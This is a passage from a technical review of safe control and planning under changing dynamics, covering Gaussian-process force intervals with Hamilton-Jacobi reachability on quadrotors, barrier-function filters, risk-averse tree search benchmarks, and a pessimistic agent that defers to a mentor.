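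k(x, x′) = σ_f² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ_f is the typical size of the force before any data, and ℓ is the distance over which it changes appreciably. Suppose σ_f is 1 m/s², ℓ is 0.5 metres, and the vehicle measures a force of −1 m/s² at a height of 1 metre, with negligible noise. At 1.5 metres, the estimate is −0.61 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 2 metres, it is −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the measurement has little effect on the estimate there.

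The system turns each estimate into an interval that contains the force with a chosen probability p. At p = 0.95, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so half a metre above the measurement it runs from −2.16 to 0.95. This gives a set-valued model, with an interval of forces at every state.

The width of these intervals has the same weakness as the standard Bayesian prior. While the kernel's settings stay fixed, the standard deviation depends on where the vehicle took its measurements and not on their values. In the example, it would be 0.80 whether the vehicle had measured −1 or −5. Fisac and colleagues refit the settings each time they compute a new set, and contradictory data can widen the intervals only at these refits. Between refits, the system needs a separate test for prior-data conflict.

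### A game against the worst force

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates which states are safe, given the intervals. Like robust planning in an MDP, it assumes an imaginary opponent, who here picks the force. But it scores each trajectory only by its closest approach to failure, rather than by the sum of its rewards.

Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest limit. In the flight tests the limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The safety value V(x) is the smallest distance that the vehicle will ever have if the controller plays as well as possible and the force is always the most harmful one in its interval. In discrete time the update has the following form, which Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) use in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*:

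V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d in the set of V(x′) )

The calculation starts with V equal to l and repeats the update until the values stop changing. Fisac and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, a partial differential equation, on a grid of states. The states where V is at least zero form the safe set. The safe controller picks the thrust with the best worst-case effect on V.

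Suppose full thrust would slow a falling vehicle by 5 m/s² if the equation were exact, and the unmodelled force can add or subtract 2 m/s². A vehicle falling at 2 m/s needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 metres to stop according to the equation, but 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 metres in the worst case. At a height of 1 metre, V is 0.33 metres and the filter does not restrict the task controller. At 0.67 metres, V is zero and the filter commands full thrust.

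If a fan now adds 3 m/s² of downward acceleration, full thrust slows the fall at only 2 m/s². The vehicle hits the floor at about 1.2 m/s, even though the filter activated at exactly the calculated point.

The guarantee requires the model to be right only on one contour, the set of states where V equals some value α. Fisac and colleagues proved that if the true force lies in its interval at every state on that contour, the safe controller can keep the vehicle inside the contour, however wrong the model is elsewhere. A vehicle with V = 0.33 can stay safe if at least one contour between 0 and 0.33 meets this condition.

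### Checking the set during flight

In the flight tests, computing a new set of intervals and a new V took about two seconds. For other systems it can take minutes. Between updates the system tracks the local confidence λ(x), which is the posterior probability that the force at the current state still lies in the interval used to compute V. With one force component,

λ(x) = Φ((d_high − m) / s) − Φ((d_low − m) / s)

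where d_low and d_high are the ends of the interval, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the force given all measurements so far, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The task controller flies the vehicle as long as V(x) is above zero and λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀. When either condition fails, the safe controller takes over, and it hands control back once both hold again.

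Just after an update, λ equals p everywhere. It falls when new measurements shift the mean towards one end of the interval. The table gives λ for p = 0.95 if s stays the same, an approximation Fisac and colleagues also made in flight.

| Shift of the mean (standard deviations) | λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.15 |

With the threshold λ₀ at 0.94, the safe controller takes over after a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations, which ordinary noise could easily cause. At 0.8 the shift must reach 1.1 standard deviations, and at 0.5 the mean must reach the end of the interval. A lower threshold interrupts the task controller less often, but makes it more likely that the force has already left the set when the filter reacts.

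The other parameter, p, determines how much uncertainty the game covers. Suppose the force in the braking example has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance from 2 m/s is 0.54 metres at p = 0.8, 0.66 metres at 0.95 and 0.98 metres at 0.997. If the interval extended 5 m/s² either way, full thrust might not stop even a slow fall, and the safe set would be empty. A low p gives the vehicle more room, but later data will fall outside the narrower intervals more often.

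The check tests whether the force is plausible, not whether it is dangerous, so a gust that lifts the vehicle away from the floor lowers λ as much as an equally strong gust that pushes it down.

### Why the local check guarantees less

Fisac and colleagues also use the result about contours to define a global confidence, γ(x). It is the posterior probability that, on at least one contour between 0 and V(x), the true force lies in its interval at every state. If the safe controller takes over when γ falls to a threshold γ₀, the vehicle stays safe for all time with probability at least γ₀, provided the Gaussian process correctly describes the force.

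A contour has infinitely many states, so a computer has to sample them. The cited numerical methods for joint normal probabilities can handle only about 25 points, enough for five points on each of five contours. Treating each contour separately and taking the best one gives a lower bound on γ and allows 25 points per contour. This still takes a lot of computation for a robot that has to react in real time, and the flight tests use the local check instead.

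The local check guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, V will not fall at the current moment. Even if each interval holds with probability 0.95, one may well fail along the vehicle's path. If errors at 25 states were independent, all 25 intervals would hold only 28% of the time. Forces at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but the local check does not calculate it.

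Suppose the downward push of 3 m/s² begins abruptly at a height of 0.7 metres. A vehicle falling at 2 m/s measures nothing unusual until it reaches that height, and then needs a full metre to stop. The global check could not predict the push either, but it accounts for uncertainty about states the vehicle has not reached, so it would tend to step in earlier when the vehicle descends into a region where that uncertainty is high.

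The fallback policy has a weakness because, when λ drops, the safe controller still uses the V computed from the intervals that the data have just contradicted. If the force is outside its interval, V may fall even when the controller chooses the thrust that the old calculation ranks as safest.

The theory also assumes that the force depends only on the state. A fan that starts in mid-flight violates this assumption because it changes the force at states the vehicle has already visited. A Gaussian process pools the old and new readings, much as a running count does. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the kernel, which gives old readings less weight.

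### The flight tests

The quadrotors flew in a room where a motion-capture system measured their position. An on-board controller kept them stable sideways, so the task controller only had to control vertical motion. It used reinforcement learning to adjust its own settings while following a reference height.

In the first test, the task controller started with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall at once. The safety filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the online check was off. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the vehicle stopped a short distance above the floor. The task controller got the vehicle to climb after about 40 seconds, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a reference that alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. The filter's interventions slowed the learning, because the algorithm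 learns little about its own commands while the filter is in control.

In the second test, the check was on and the system could update its intervals. After 10 seconds of flight, it replaced the initial bound with one from the Gaussian process, which had too little data, so the new safe set was too large. The measured forces soon came close to the ends of the new intervals, λ fell, and the safe controller repeatedly kept the vehicle from descending. A second update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and loss of confidence caused no further overrides. Nothing in the room had changed, so the check is also useful when the model is wrong from the start.

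The fan test used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s². The fan stood on the floor, pointing sideways and slightly upwards, so the wind was strongest near the ground. When the wind started at about 45 seconds, the controllers that kept the vehicle level had to work harder, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the check, the vehicle hit the ground repeatedly, and again when the reference next took it into the wind. With the check, the safe controller took over near the floor, and the vehicle stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

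The two flights used the same bound, so the check probably explains the difference. But Fisac and colleagues describe only one flight of each kind and do not report λ₀ or the detection delay. The setup also favored the fallback policy, because the thrust that was safest near the floor under the old calculation also lifted the vehicle out of the wind. If the wind had grown stronger with height, the same retreat could have been dangerous.

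The system did not recompute its safe set during the fan test, so it could not determine whether it could return. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) added this step in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, in a simulation with a simplified fan. When the wind began, the vehicle withdrew to a smaller safe region, then gathered data and computed a new safe set. This fan pushed the vehicle upwards, away from the floor, and once the model included that force, the filter let the vehicle fly low again. Updating the safe set took 2.43 seconds with the original method and 0.71 seconds with a faster one, but collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took up most of the wait.

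### Growth with the number of state variables

The flight tests needed only two state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10⁴ points in total. A full description of a quadrotor has twelve variables (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, each in three dimensions), and a grid at the same resolution would have 10²⁴ points.

The fastest recent solver, from Weekly and Bayen's *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), takes 0.22 seconds on a graphics processor to solve a problem with four variables and 6.8 million cells. At that rate per cell, 10²⁴ cells would take about a billion years.

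For three or four variables, though, such a solver can recompute the safe set while the robot moves. It solves a standard problem with three variables 112 times a second, and one with four variables and 31 points per variable in 16 milliseconds. Once a robot had an estimate of the new dynamics, it could therefore replace an outdated safe set within a fraction of a second. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen say they "only move the constants". They leave testing the solver as a safety filter under shifting disturbances to future work.

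Herbert and colleagues shrink the problem by splitting their ten-variable quadrotor model into three groups of variables that don't affect one another. Motion along each horizontal axis involves four variables, and vertical motion involves two. With 50 grid points per variable, the split reduces the total number of cells from about 10¹⁷ to about 12.5 million. It requires the vehicle to stay close to level and ignores rotation about the vertical axis.

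Even after the split, computing a new safe set for a changed wind took 3.1 hours. Starting from the old safe set cut this to 22 minutes. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) had shown that this shortcut can make the result too cautious but never too permissive. Solving first on a coarse grid cut the time further, to 2 minutes. In a simulated flight, with other programs running on the same computer, an update took 3.3 minutes on average. The vehicle had to stay within a smaller region until the update finished, so wind that changed every minute would keep it there permanently.

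Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested rapid updating on a real quadrotor in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*. The vehicle had to fly through a narrow passage while a fan blew across it. With a four-variable model and two to five updates a second, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. When the filter kept assuming still air, the vehicle hit the wall in all 10. However, the researchers had measured the range of forces for each fan speed beforehand, and a simulated sensor supplied the wind information. The vehicle therefore didn't face the hard part of the earlier fan test, which was inferring from its own prediction errors that the dynamics had changed.

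### Safety filters without a grid

Control barrier functions avoid solving the game over the whole state space. A barrier function h is positive inside a safe region, and the filter permits only actions that keep h from falling too fast, for example by requiring h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x) at every step, for some α between 0 and 1. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) combined such functions with the same kind of Gaussian-process intervals, in simulation. The method still has to check the condition at many sampled states, but these can be far apart where the safety margin is large. A valid h is hard to find. The method restricts h to a family of simple shapes, so the resulting safe region may leave out much of the true safe set.

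*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a bank of up to 250,000 candidate models, each with different values for unknowns such as wind and payload. At every step, the filter adds up each candidate's prediction errors over a short recent window, then picks an action that satisfies the barrier condition under every candidate whose error is close to the lowest. Once the window has moved past a change, observations from before it no longer affect the choice. In simulated flights with an unknown payload and abrupt wind reversals, the quadrotor reached its goal safely from every random starting point, while other adaptive and robust methods succeeded between 0% and 88% of the time.

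The guarantee holds only if at least one of the retained candidates does not overestimate safety, and if some action satisfies all the conditions at once. The designer has to choose by experiment how close a candidate's error must be to the lowest error for the candidate to be retained. The number of candidates needed also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, because the bank has to cover every combination of their values. A bank of 250,000 candidates allows about 22 values for each of four unknowns, but fewer than three for each of twelve.

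Neural networks can approximate V for many more state variables. Feng and colleagues trained networks on problems with up to 80 variables. In one with 13, a quadrotor had to fly through a gate without exceeding strict speed limits. The network classed only 3.73% of all states as safe, because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states. A statistical test then certified a region covering 3.65% of all states, where at most 1% of flights end in a violation. This guarantee is weaker than that of a grid solution, which is safe against every force in the set, up to numerical error. *ConDR* (2026) notes that such networks give the exact V only in the limit of zero error everywhere, and proposes training them to overestimate the unsafe region.

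Training took Feng and colleagues about an hour, far too long to repeat when the wind changes. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a family of value functions in advance, each for a wind that strengthens at a different rate. In flight, the vehicle measures the wind and how fast it is changing, then uses the matching function. The method needs a known limit on how sharply the wind varies from place to place. It also assumes that the wind at each place stays constant, which a fan that starts suddenly would violate.

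All these filters also require the robot's state. Fisac and colleagues had a motion-capture system, but a robot outdoors has to estimate its position from noisy sensors. In 2,000 simulated flights in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), a robot whose ordinary reachability filter received estimated positions collided 70.8% of the time, because the filter stepped in too late. Adding the estimator's uncertainty to the state made the filter treat a larger region as unsafe and step in sooner, but it also increased the number of state variables from six to nine. For robots that use cameras, no one can write down a short list of state variables, so some researchers compute reachability in a representation that a world model has learned.

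## Tree search that plays safe until it has learned the new dynamics

A safety filter depends on working out which states are safe before the robot reaches them, and doing this for every state takes most of the computation. Tree search covers only what can follow from the agent's current state. It branches over the available actions and the states each could lead to, searches a few moves ahead and returns the best first action. After the agent moves, the search starts again from the new state.

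Researchers have built worst-case planning into tree search for agents whose environment changes. RATS (risk-averse tree search) assumes that the agent always knows the current dynamics but not how they will change next. A later algorithm, ADA-MCTS (adaptive Monte Carlo tree search), assumes that the agent has a model of the old dynamics and is told when those dynamics no longer hold.

### Planning against a bounded rate of change

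*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) studies MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards change over time at a bounded rate. At each decision the agent receives an exact model of the current dynamics, called a snapshot, but no forecast. A glider is in roughly this position if it can measure the air around it but cannot predict how the air will move later.

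They measure the speed of change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it moves. Moving 0.1 of the probability by two grid cells gives a distance of 0.2. For every state and action, the transition probabilities at times t and t′ must satisfy

W(p_t, p_t′) ≤ L · |t − t′|

where L is the maximum rate of change. Rewards have a similar limit. When RATS looks k steps ahead, it considers all dynamics within a distance of k·L from the snapshot and plans for the most harmful. The set of plausible dynamics therefore contains only the snapshot at the present moment and grows with every step of look-ahead.

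Suppose the robot at the canal currently has a success rate of 0.9 when crossing the ice, success and falling are a distance of 1 apart, and L is 0.1. The worst-case success rate is 0.9 for crossing now and drops by 0.1 with each step of delay, reaching 0.6 after three steps. Crossing is worthwhile only above the break-even rate of two-thirds, so the robot would cross now, but if the ice were three steps away, it would plan to take the bridge. Each new snapshot resets the set, so if the robot reached the ice anyway and the rate was still 0.9, it would cross.

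To find the worst case quickly, Lecarpentier and Rachelson use a formula that shifts probability from the snapshot towards the single worst next state until it reaches the limit. The formula is correct for two outcomes, but with three or more it can miss the worst case, because a slightly better state may be much closer. Suppose an action currently always leads to a state worth 10. A state worth 0 is at a distance of 1 from it, and a state worth −1 is at a distance of 10. With a limit of 1, the formula moves a tenth of the probability to the distant state, which gives a value of 8.9, but moving all of it to the nearby state would give 0. A planner that uses the formula can therefore be much less cautious than the definition of RATS requires.

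RATS also examines every branch down to a fixed depth. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, the tree has 1,728 end points at a depth of three moves, about 3 million at six and 9 trillion at twelve.

The original experiment used a search depth of six on a small grid called the non-stationary bridge. The agent starts between two goals, and the nearer one, on the right, has more holes around it. At first every move succeeds. Then one or both sides become slippery, until a sideways move slips up or down with a probability of 0.45 each. RATS went left at the start. A planner that assumed at each step that the current dynamics would last went right, and did well when only the left side became slippery but badly when only the right side did. RATS's average return over its worst 5% of episodes was higher than this planner's in every variant. It was also higher than that of a planner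 that knew all the future changes, because that planner maximised its average return over all episodes.

The limit on the rate of change had little effect in this experiment, because L was 1. If distance is counted in grid cells, the cells a move can reach are at most two apart. Two or more steps ahead, the set therefore allows all the probability to fall on the worst neighbouring cell.

### Searching without knowing the new dynamics

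Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act as You Learn*, object that an agent rarely receives an exact model of its new environment, and that it has no reason to stay pessimistic about places it has come to know. Their algorithm, ADA-MCTS, is designed for a single abrupt change in the transition probabilities, but it does not detect that change. The agent is notified that the dynamics have changed but not how, and Luo and colleagues suggest that an anomaly detector could send the notification in practice. Their results therefore do not include any performance lost to false alarms or detection delays.

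Monte Carlo tree search samples trajectories instead of examining every branch. At each state it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the average return of the action in earlier simulations, N(s) and N(s, a) count visits to the state and uses of the action, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Ordinary search then draws the next state from the model's probabilities. The cautious version always moves to the worst successor, meaning the reachable next state with the lowest estimated value. This is the same as giving every reachable state a probability interval from 0 to 1, so the search uses the model only to determine which states can follow which.

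ADA-MCTS switches between the two kinds of search, and can use both within one tree. Its world model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Drawing the weights N times gives N predictions for the same state and action, each with a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i². The two kinds of uncertainty are then

epistemic(s, a) = Σ (μ_i − μ̄)² / (N − 1)

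aleatoric = the average of σ_i² over all the draws and over a set of state-action pairs

where μ̄ is the average of the N means. The search computes both for the new model and for the old one, and samples normally from the new model only if

epistemic_new(s, a) − epistemic_old(s, a) ≤ 0.02 and aleatoric_new − aleatoric_old ≤ 0

Otherwise, the search assumes the worst successor according to the old model. The result of the epistemic test can vary by state and action, while the aleatoric test has one result for the whole environment.

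The new network starts with the old network's weights, so it does not have to relearn everything. It also receives a few extra inputs, called latent parameters, which describe how the current environment differs from others and start at random values. After the agent has collected 50 transitions, it retrains the model every fifth episode. It cannot revise the model during an episode, even when the outcomes are surprising.

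Copying the weights is risky because if the new network's uncertainty estimates were the same as the old network's, both differences would be zero and both tests would pass. The search would then sample normally from a stale model. The agent is cautious after a notification only if the random latent parameters make the new network less certain than the old one.

With these settings, the threshold of zero for aleatoric uncertainty means that ADA-MCTS can stop being cautious only if the new environment is no more random than the old one. On a grid where a move succeeds with probability p and slips to each side with probability (1 − p)/2, the variance of the landing position is 1 − p². This is zero at p = 1, 0.51 at p = 0.7 and 0.84 at p = 0.4. If the ground became more slippery, an accurate model of it would therefore fail the aleatoric test however much data the agent had collected.

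An ablation study by Luo and colleagues fits this account. They compared ADA-MCTS with a version that always assumes the worst next state and never learns the new dynamics. On the lake and cliff grids, this purely cautious version did much better than ordinary search when the ground was more slippery. ADA-MCTS began to outperform it only as the grids became nearly deterministic.

### What caution gained and what it cost

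Luo and colleagues trained the old model at p = 0.7 on three grid worlds, then moved the agent to versions with p between 0.4 and 1.0. On the frozen lake, a 4-by-4 grid, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In cliff walking, the short route runs along the edge of a cliff, and every step carries a small penalty. The bridge is the grid from the RATS experiment with an extra hole, and a failed move there sends the agent in the opposite direction. Each Monte Carlo search ran 30,000 simulations. RATS searched to a depth of three because searching deeper took hours per decision. The table lists average discounted rewards.

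| Grid | p | Ordinary search, old model | Ordinary search, true new dynamics | RATS, true old dynamics | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 0.4 | −0.518 | 0.629 | 0.079 | 0.778 |
| Cliff walking | 0.8 | 0.279 | 0.464 | 0.625 | 0.871 |
| Cliff walking | 1.0 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 0.694 |
| Frozen lake | 0.4 | −0.892 | −0.882 | 0.264 | 0.426 |
| Frozen lake | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.689 | 0.169 | 0.490 |
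| Frozen lake | 1.0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.782 |
| Bridge | 0.4 | −0.707 | −0.697 | −0.684 | −0.642 |
| Bridge | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.245 | −0.044 | 0.109 |
| Bridge | 1.0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.000 | 0.183 |

Caution helped most on slippery ground. In cliff walking at p = 0.4, ordinary search with the stale model scored −0.518 and ADA-MCTS scored 0.778. ADA-MCTS also scored higher than RATS in 16 of 18 comparisons in which RATS knew the true new dynamics, although on the frozen lake several of these differences were smaller than the margins of error. ADA-MCTS took 4 to 7 seconds per decision, and RATS took 20 to 25. Even 4 seconds is too long for a quadrotor, which may have to react within a fraction of a second.

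At p = 1.0, where moves never fail, caution only lowered reward. On the frozen lake, ordinary search with the stale model scored 0.988, because a route that works on slippery ice also works when the ice is not slippery. ADA-MCTS scored 0.782, and RATS with the old dynamics scored 0.000. RATS may have stayed in place because it kept choosing moves that were safe under the old dynamics, such as walking into a wall and waiting for a slip to carry it sideways, which never happens at p = 1.0.

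Ties between actions could also explain a score of zero. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is zero and neither action reaches the reward, so a robust planner may choose either, although the second is better for every other value of ξ. They propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one for which no other policy does at least as well under all possible transition probabilities and better under some. This would keep the worst-case guarantee and avoid some pointless inaction.

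Better knowledge of the new dynamics cannot explain all of ADA-MCTS's advantage. On the frozen lake at p = 0.4, ordinary search scored −0.882 even when given the true new dynamics. If a fall scores −1 and reaching the goal scores +1, it reached the goal in only about 6% of episodes. A planner that knows the dynamics exactly and maximises its average reward should do at least as well as any cautious agent, so this search was far from finding the best policy.

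Other settings can make ordinary search much stronger. In *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned the exploration constant c to 50. Given the new dynamics, their ordinary search reached the goal of a frozen lake about 76% of the time at p = 0.433. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but part of the apparent benefit of caution in Luo and colleagues' experiments may come from compensating for a weak search.

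Pettet and colleagues also propose a method without any pessimism for agents that know the new dynamics. It scores each action by

α · Q_old(s, a) + (1 − α) · G_new(s, a)

where Q_old is the value the agent learned before the change, G_new is the estimate from a fresh search, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. When they changed the lake from no slipping to p = 1/3, the old policy scored 0.12, fresh search 0.866 and the combination 0.936. The old values help because the search has too little time to work out everything again.

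The theory assumes a limit on the total change in the dynamics instead of its rate. If each action's transition probabilities change by at most η in total, and rewards lie between −R and R, the best achievable values change by at most γηR/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this bound is 9,900η. Two values can differ by at most 200 here, so the bound is informative only when η is below about 0.02. The change from no slipping to p = 1/3 has an η of 1.33, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

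### When no policy is safe

On the bridge at p = 0.4, all the methods scored between −0.642 and −0.707. Every route passes close to holes, and Luo and colleagues conclude that risk aversion has no clear advantage when the agent cannot avoid the danger. When the bridge stopped being slippery, caution hurt ADA-MCTS, which scored 0.183 compared with 0.729 for ordinary search. If the discount factor is 0.9, an agent would earn those scores by reaching a goal in about 16 moves and three moves, respectively.

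The search does not account for how likely an action's worst successor is. Suppose the robot needs to cross the canal and can choose between ice that breaks 1% of the time and ice that breaks 40% of the time. The worst successor is a fall in both cases, so the search gives both crossings the same value of −20. If the robot can stay where it is, it will never cross.

Assuming the worst successor makes sense when some actions cannot lead to disaster. In cliff walking, the agent can keep a row of cells between itself and the edge, so that no single slip can take it over the edge. In most real environments, every action has some small chance of a very bad outcome, and a planner that ignores probabilities cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. If the planner finds possible successors by sampling, its caution also depends on how long it searches. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000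 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples, but is almost certain to appear in 10,000.

Limiting how far the probabilities can move avoids this. If the success rates of the two crossings could each fall by at most 0.1, the worst cases would be 0.89 and 0.5, and the robot would choose the first. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) built a Monte Carlo tree search that plans for the worst case within such limits. They proved that the error in its value estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, the same rate as in ordinary search.

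In one test, the agent planned for a frozen lake where moves slip with probability 0.3, then acted on lakes with other slip probabilities. The table gives success rates for ordinary search and for search using each of three measures of how far the dynamics may be from the model.

| True slip probability | Ordinary search | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
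| 0.3 (model correct) | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

The choice of distance mattered more than whether the search was robust, since the total-variation version was hardly better than ordinary search. The robust versions also beat ordinary search when the model was exactly right, which again suggests that ordinary search had not found a good policy. Dam and colleagues describe their formulation as overly conservative and plan to look for less cautious ones.

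Other planners keep a single model and change how they score actions. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) scores each action by its average result over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. If the robot considers the worst 5%, the crossing that fails 1% of the time is worth 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4, and the one that fails 40% of the time is worth −20, so the robot would take the first and refuse the second. A second version of the algorithm adds a Wasserstein set, because a search with few samples estimates rare outcomes badly. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) provides a provably correct search for the entropic risk measure, which gives worse outcomes more weight. These measures distinguish a rare disaster from a common one, but they rely on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong after a change.

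### Later tests of the same algorithms

Luo and others from the same group later tested ADA-MCTS and RATS again in *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of standard environments with changing dynamics and compared six algorithms on them. On the frozen lake, p changed from 0.7 to a new value after the first move, and the agents did not learn it. The table gives average rewards, where 1 means that the agent always reached the goal. The old policy is a neural network that was trained before the change and acts without search.

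| New p | Old policy | Ordinary search | RATS | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

ADA-MCTS performed best only after the largest change. At p = 0.8, it did much worse than simply keeping the old policy. However, it ran only 100 simulations per decision on this grid, compared with 30,000 in the earlier study, so these results may mainly reflect too little search.

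RATS scored almost the same on the lake when Keplinger and colleagues gave it the new dynamics (0.61, 0.86 and 0.97). That would make sense if its set of plausible dynamics is so wide that only the positions of the holes matter. But on the bridge at p = 0.4, where no route is safe and the agent has to know how dangerous each one is, being given the new dynamics raised its score from −0.98 to 0.34.

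The cliff-walking results cast doubt on how safe these agents are. In this version, a fall scores −100 and returns the agent to the start, every other step scores −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 moves. After a change from no slipping to p = 0.4, ADA-MCTS scored −1,503 on average and RATS scored −778. If episodes ran to the limit, ADA-MCTS fell about 13 times per episode and RATS about six. At p = 0.8, AlphaZero, a search guided by a neural network trained on the old dynamics, scored 64, while RATS scored −232 and ADA-MCTS −524. AlphaZero has no mechanism for caution, so a well-trained guide for the search helped more here than worst-case planning.

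Keplinger and colleagues also tested changes that continued over several moves. On a lake where p fell from 1.0 to 0.4 in three steps, RATS scored 0.71, ADA-MCTS 0.59 and ordinary search 0.24. In cliff walking, where p fell by 0.02 at each of the first ten moves, AlphaZero scored 76 and ADA-MCTS −1,145. ADA-MCTS retrains only between episodes, so these changes end before it can learn anything about them. Over a long sequence of changes, an agent that starts cautiously after each one may spend most of its time being cautious. For such sequences, *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks* (2025) adjusts the exploration term of the search so that the agent can reuse what it learned in earlier environments.

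## An agent that plans for its worst plausible world model and defers to a human

ADA-MCTS assumes the worst about each move in a small grid world and must be told that the dynamics have changed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst of several complete world models, which can include changing dynamics. As its fallback policy, the agent hands control to a mentor, who may be human, when the mentor might do much better or when every plan the agent has could turn out worthless. The agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power, so it is supported by theorems rather than experiments.

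### World models that cover the whole history

Cohen and Hutter's world models give the probability of the next observation and reward given everything the agent has seen and done so far, without assuming an MDP. The agent starts with a countable set of such models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled to the same range.

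At every step, the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and retains the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designer chooses. It then looks for the policy π that attains

max over π of min over ν in the retained set of V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the value of π if model ν is correct. The retained models form a set-valued model made up of whole world models instead of separate intervals. This avoids some of the pessimism of interval MDPs, because the worst case has to be a single model that holds for the whole plan.

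Such a cautious planner has no reason to try anything new, so it explores only by deferring to the mentor. The Mentee agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explores in the same way but otherwise maximises its average reward over all its models.

The pessimistic agent also keeps a posterior over the policies that the mentor might be following. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of that policy in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers if

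X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

Z is a new random number above zero at each step, for example drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor would do much better in some model that the agent cannot yet rule out, which is also when the agent has most to learn. If Y is zero, every available plan is worthless in at least one retained model.

### A robot with three models

Suppose the robot at the canal has three models of the ice. In the third, the robot sinks on its next crossing and never earns another reward.

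| Model | Weight | Value of crossing | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ice | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Soft ice | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Breaking ice | 0.04 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that averages over the models values the crossing at 0.76 and goes across. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models, so its worst case for the crossing is 0.6 and it also goes across. With β = 0.97, it keeps all three models, values the crossing at 0 and takes the bridge. Using the bridge never changes the models' weights, so without a mentor the robot would keep taking it forever.

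Suppose the robot is certain the mentor would cross. It draws the firm-ice model 60% of the time, which gives X = 0.9. Since Y is 0.5, it then defers if Z is below 0.4, which has a 20% chance of happening. It draws the soft-ice model 36% of the time and then defers with a 5% chance. Overall, it defers on about one decision in seven. If the mentor steers it safely across, the breaking-ice model has made a false prediction and its weight drops to zero. The worst case for crossing is now at least 0.6, so the robot will cross by itself from then on.

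But if the ice breaks while the mentor is in control, the robot sinks, so its safety depends on the mentor's judgement. If the robot is certain that the mentor always takes the bridge, X never exceeds Y, and the robot neither asks nor learns whether the ice would hold.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

The theorems assume that the agent's world models include the true environment and that its mentor policies include the mentor's true policy, both with prior weight above zero. The performance results also assume that every reward the agent receives exceeds some fixed positive amount, although its models may predict zero reward.

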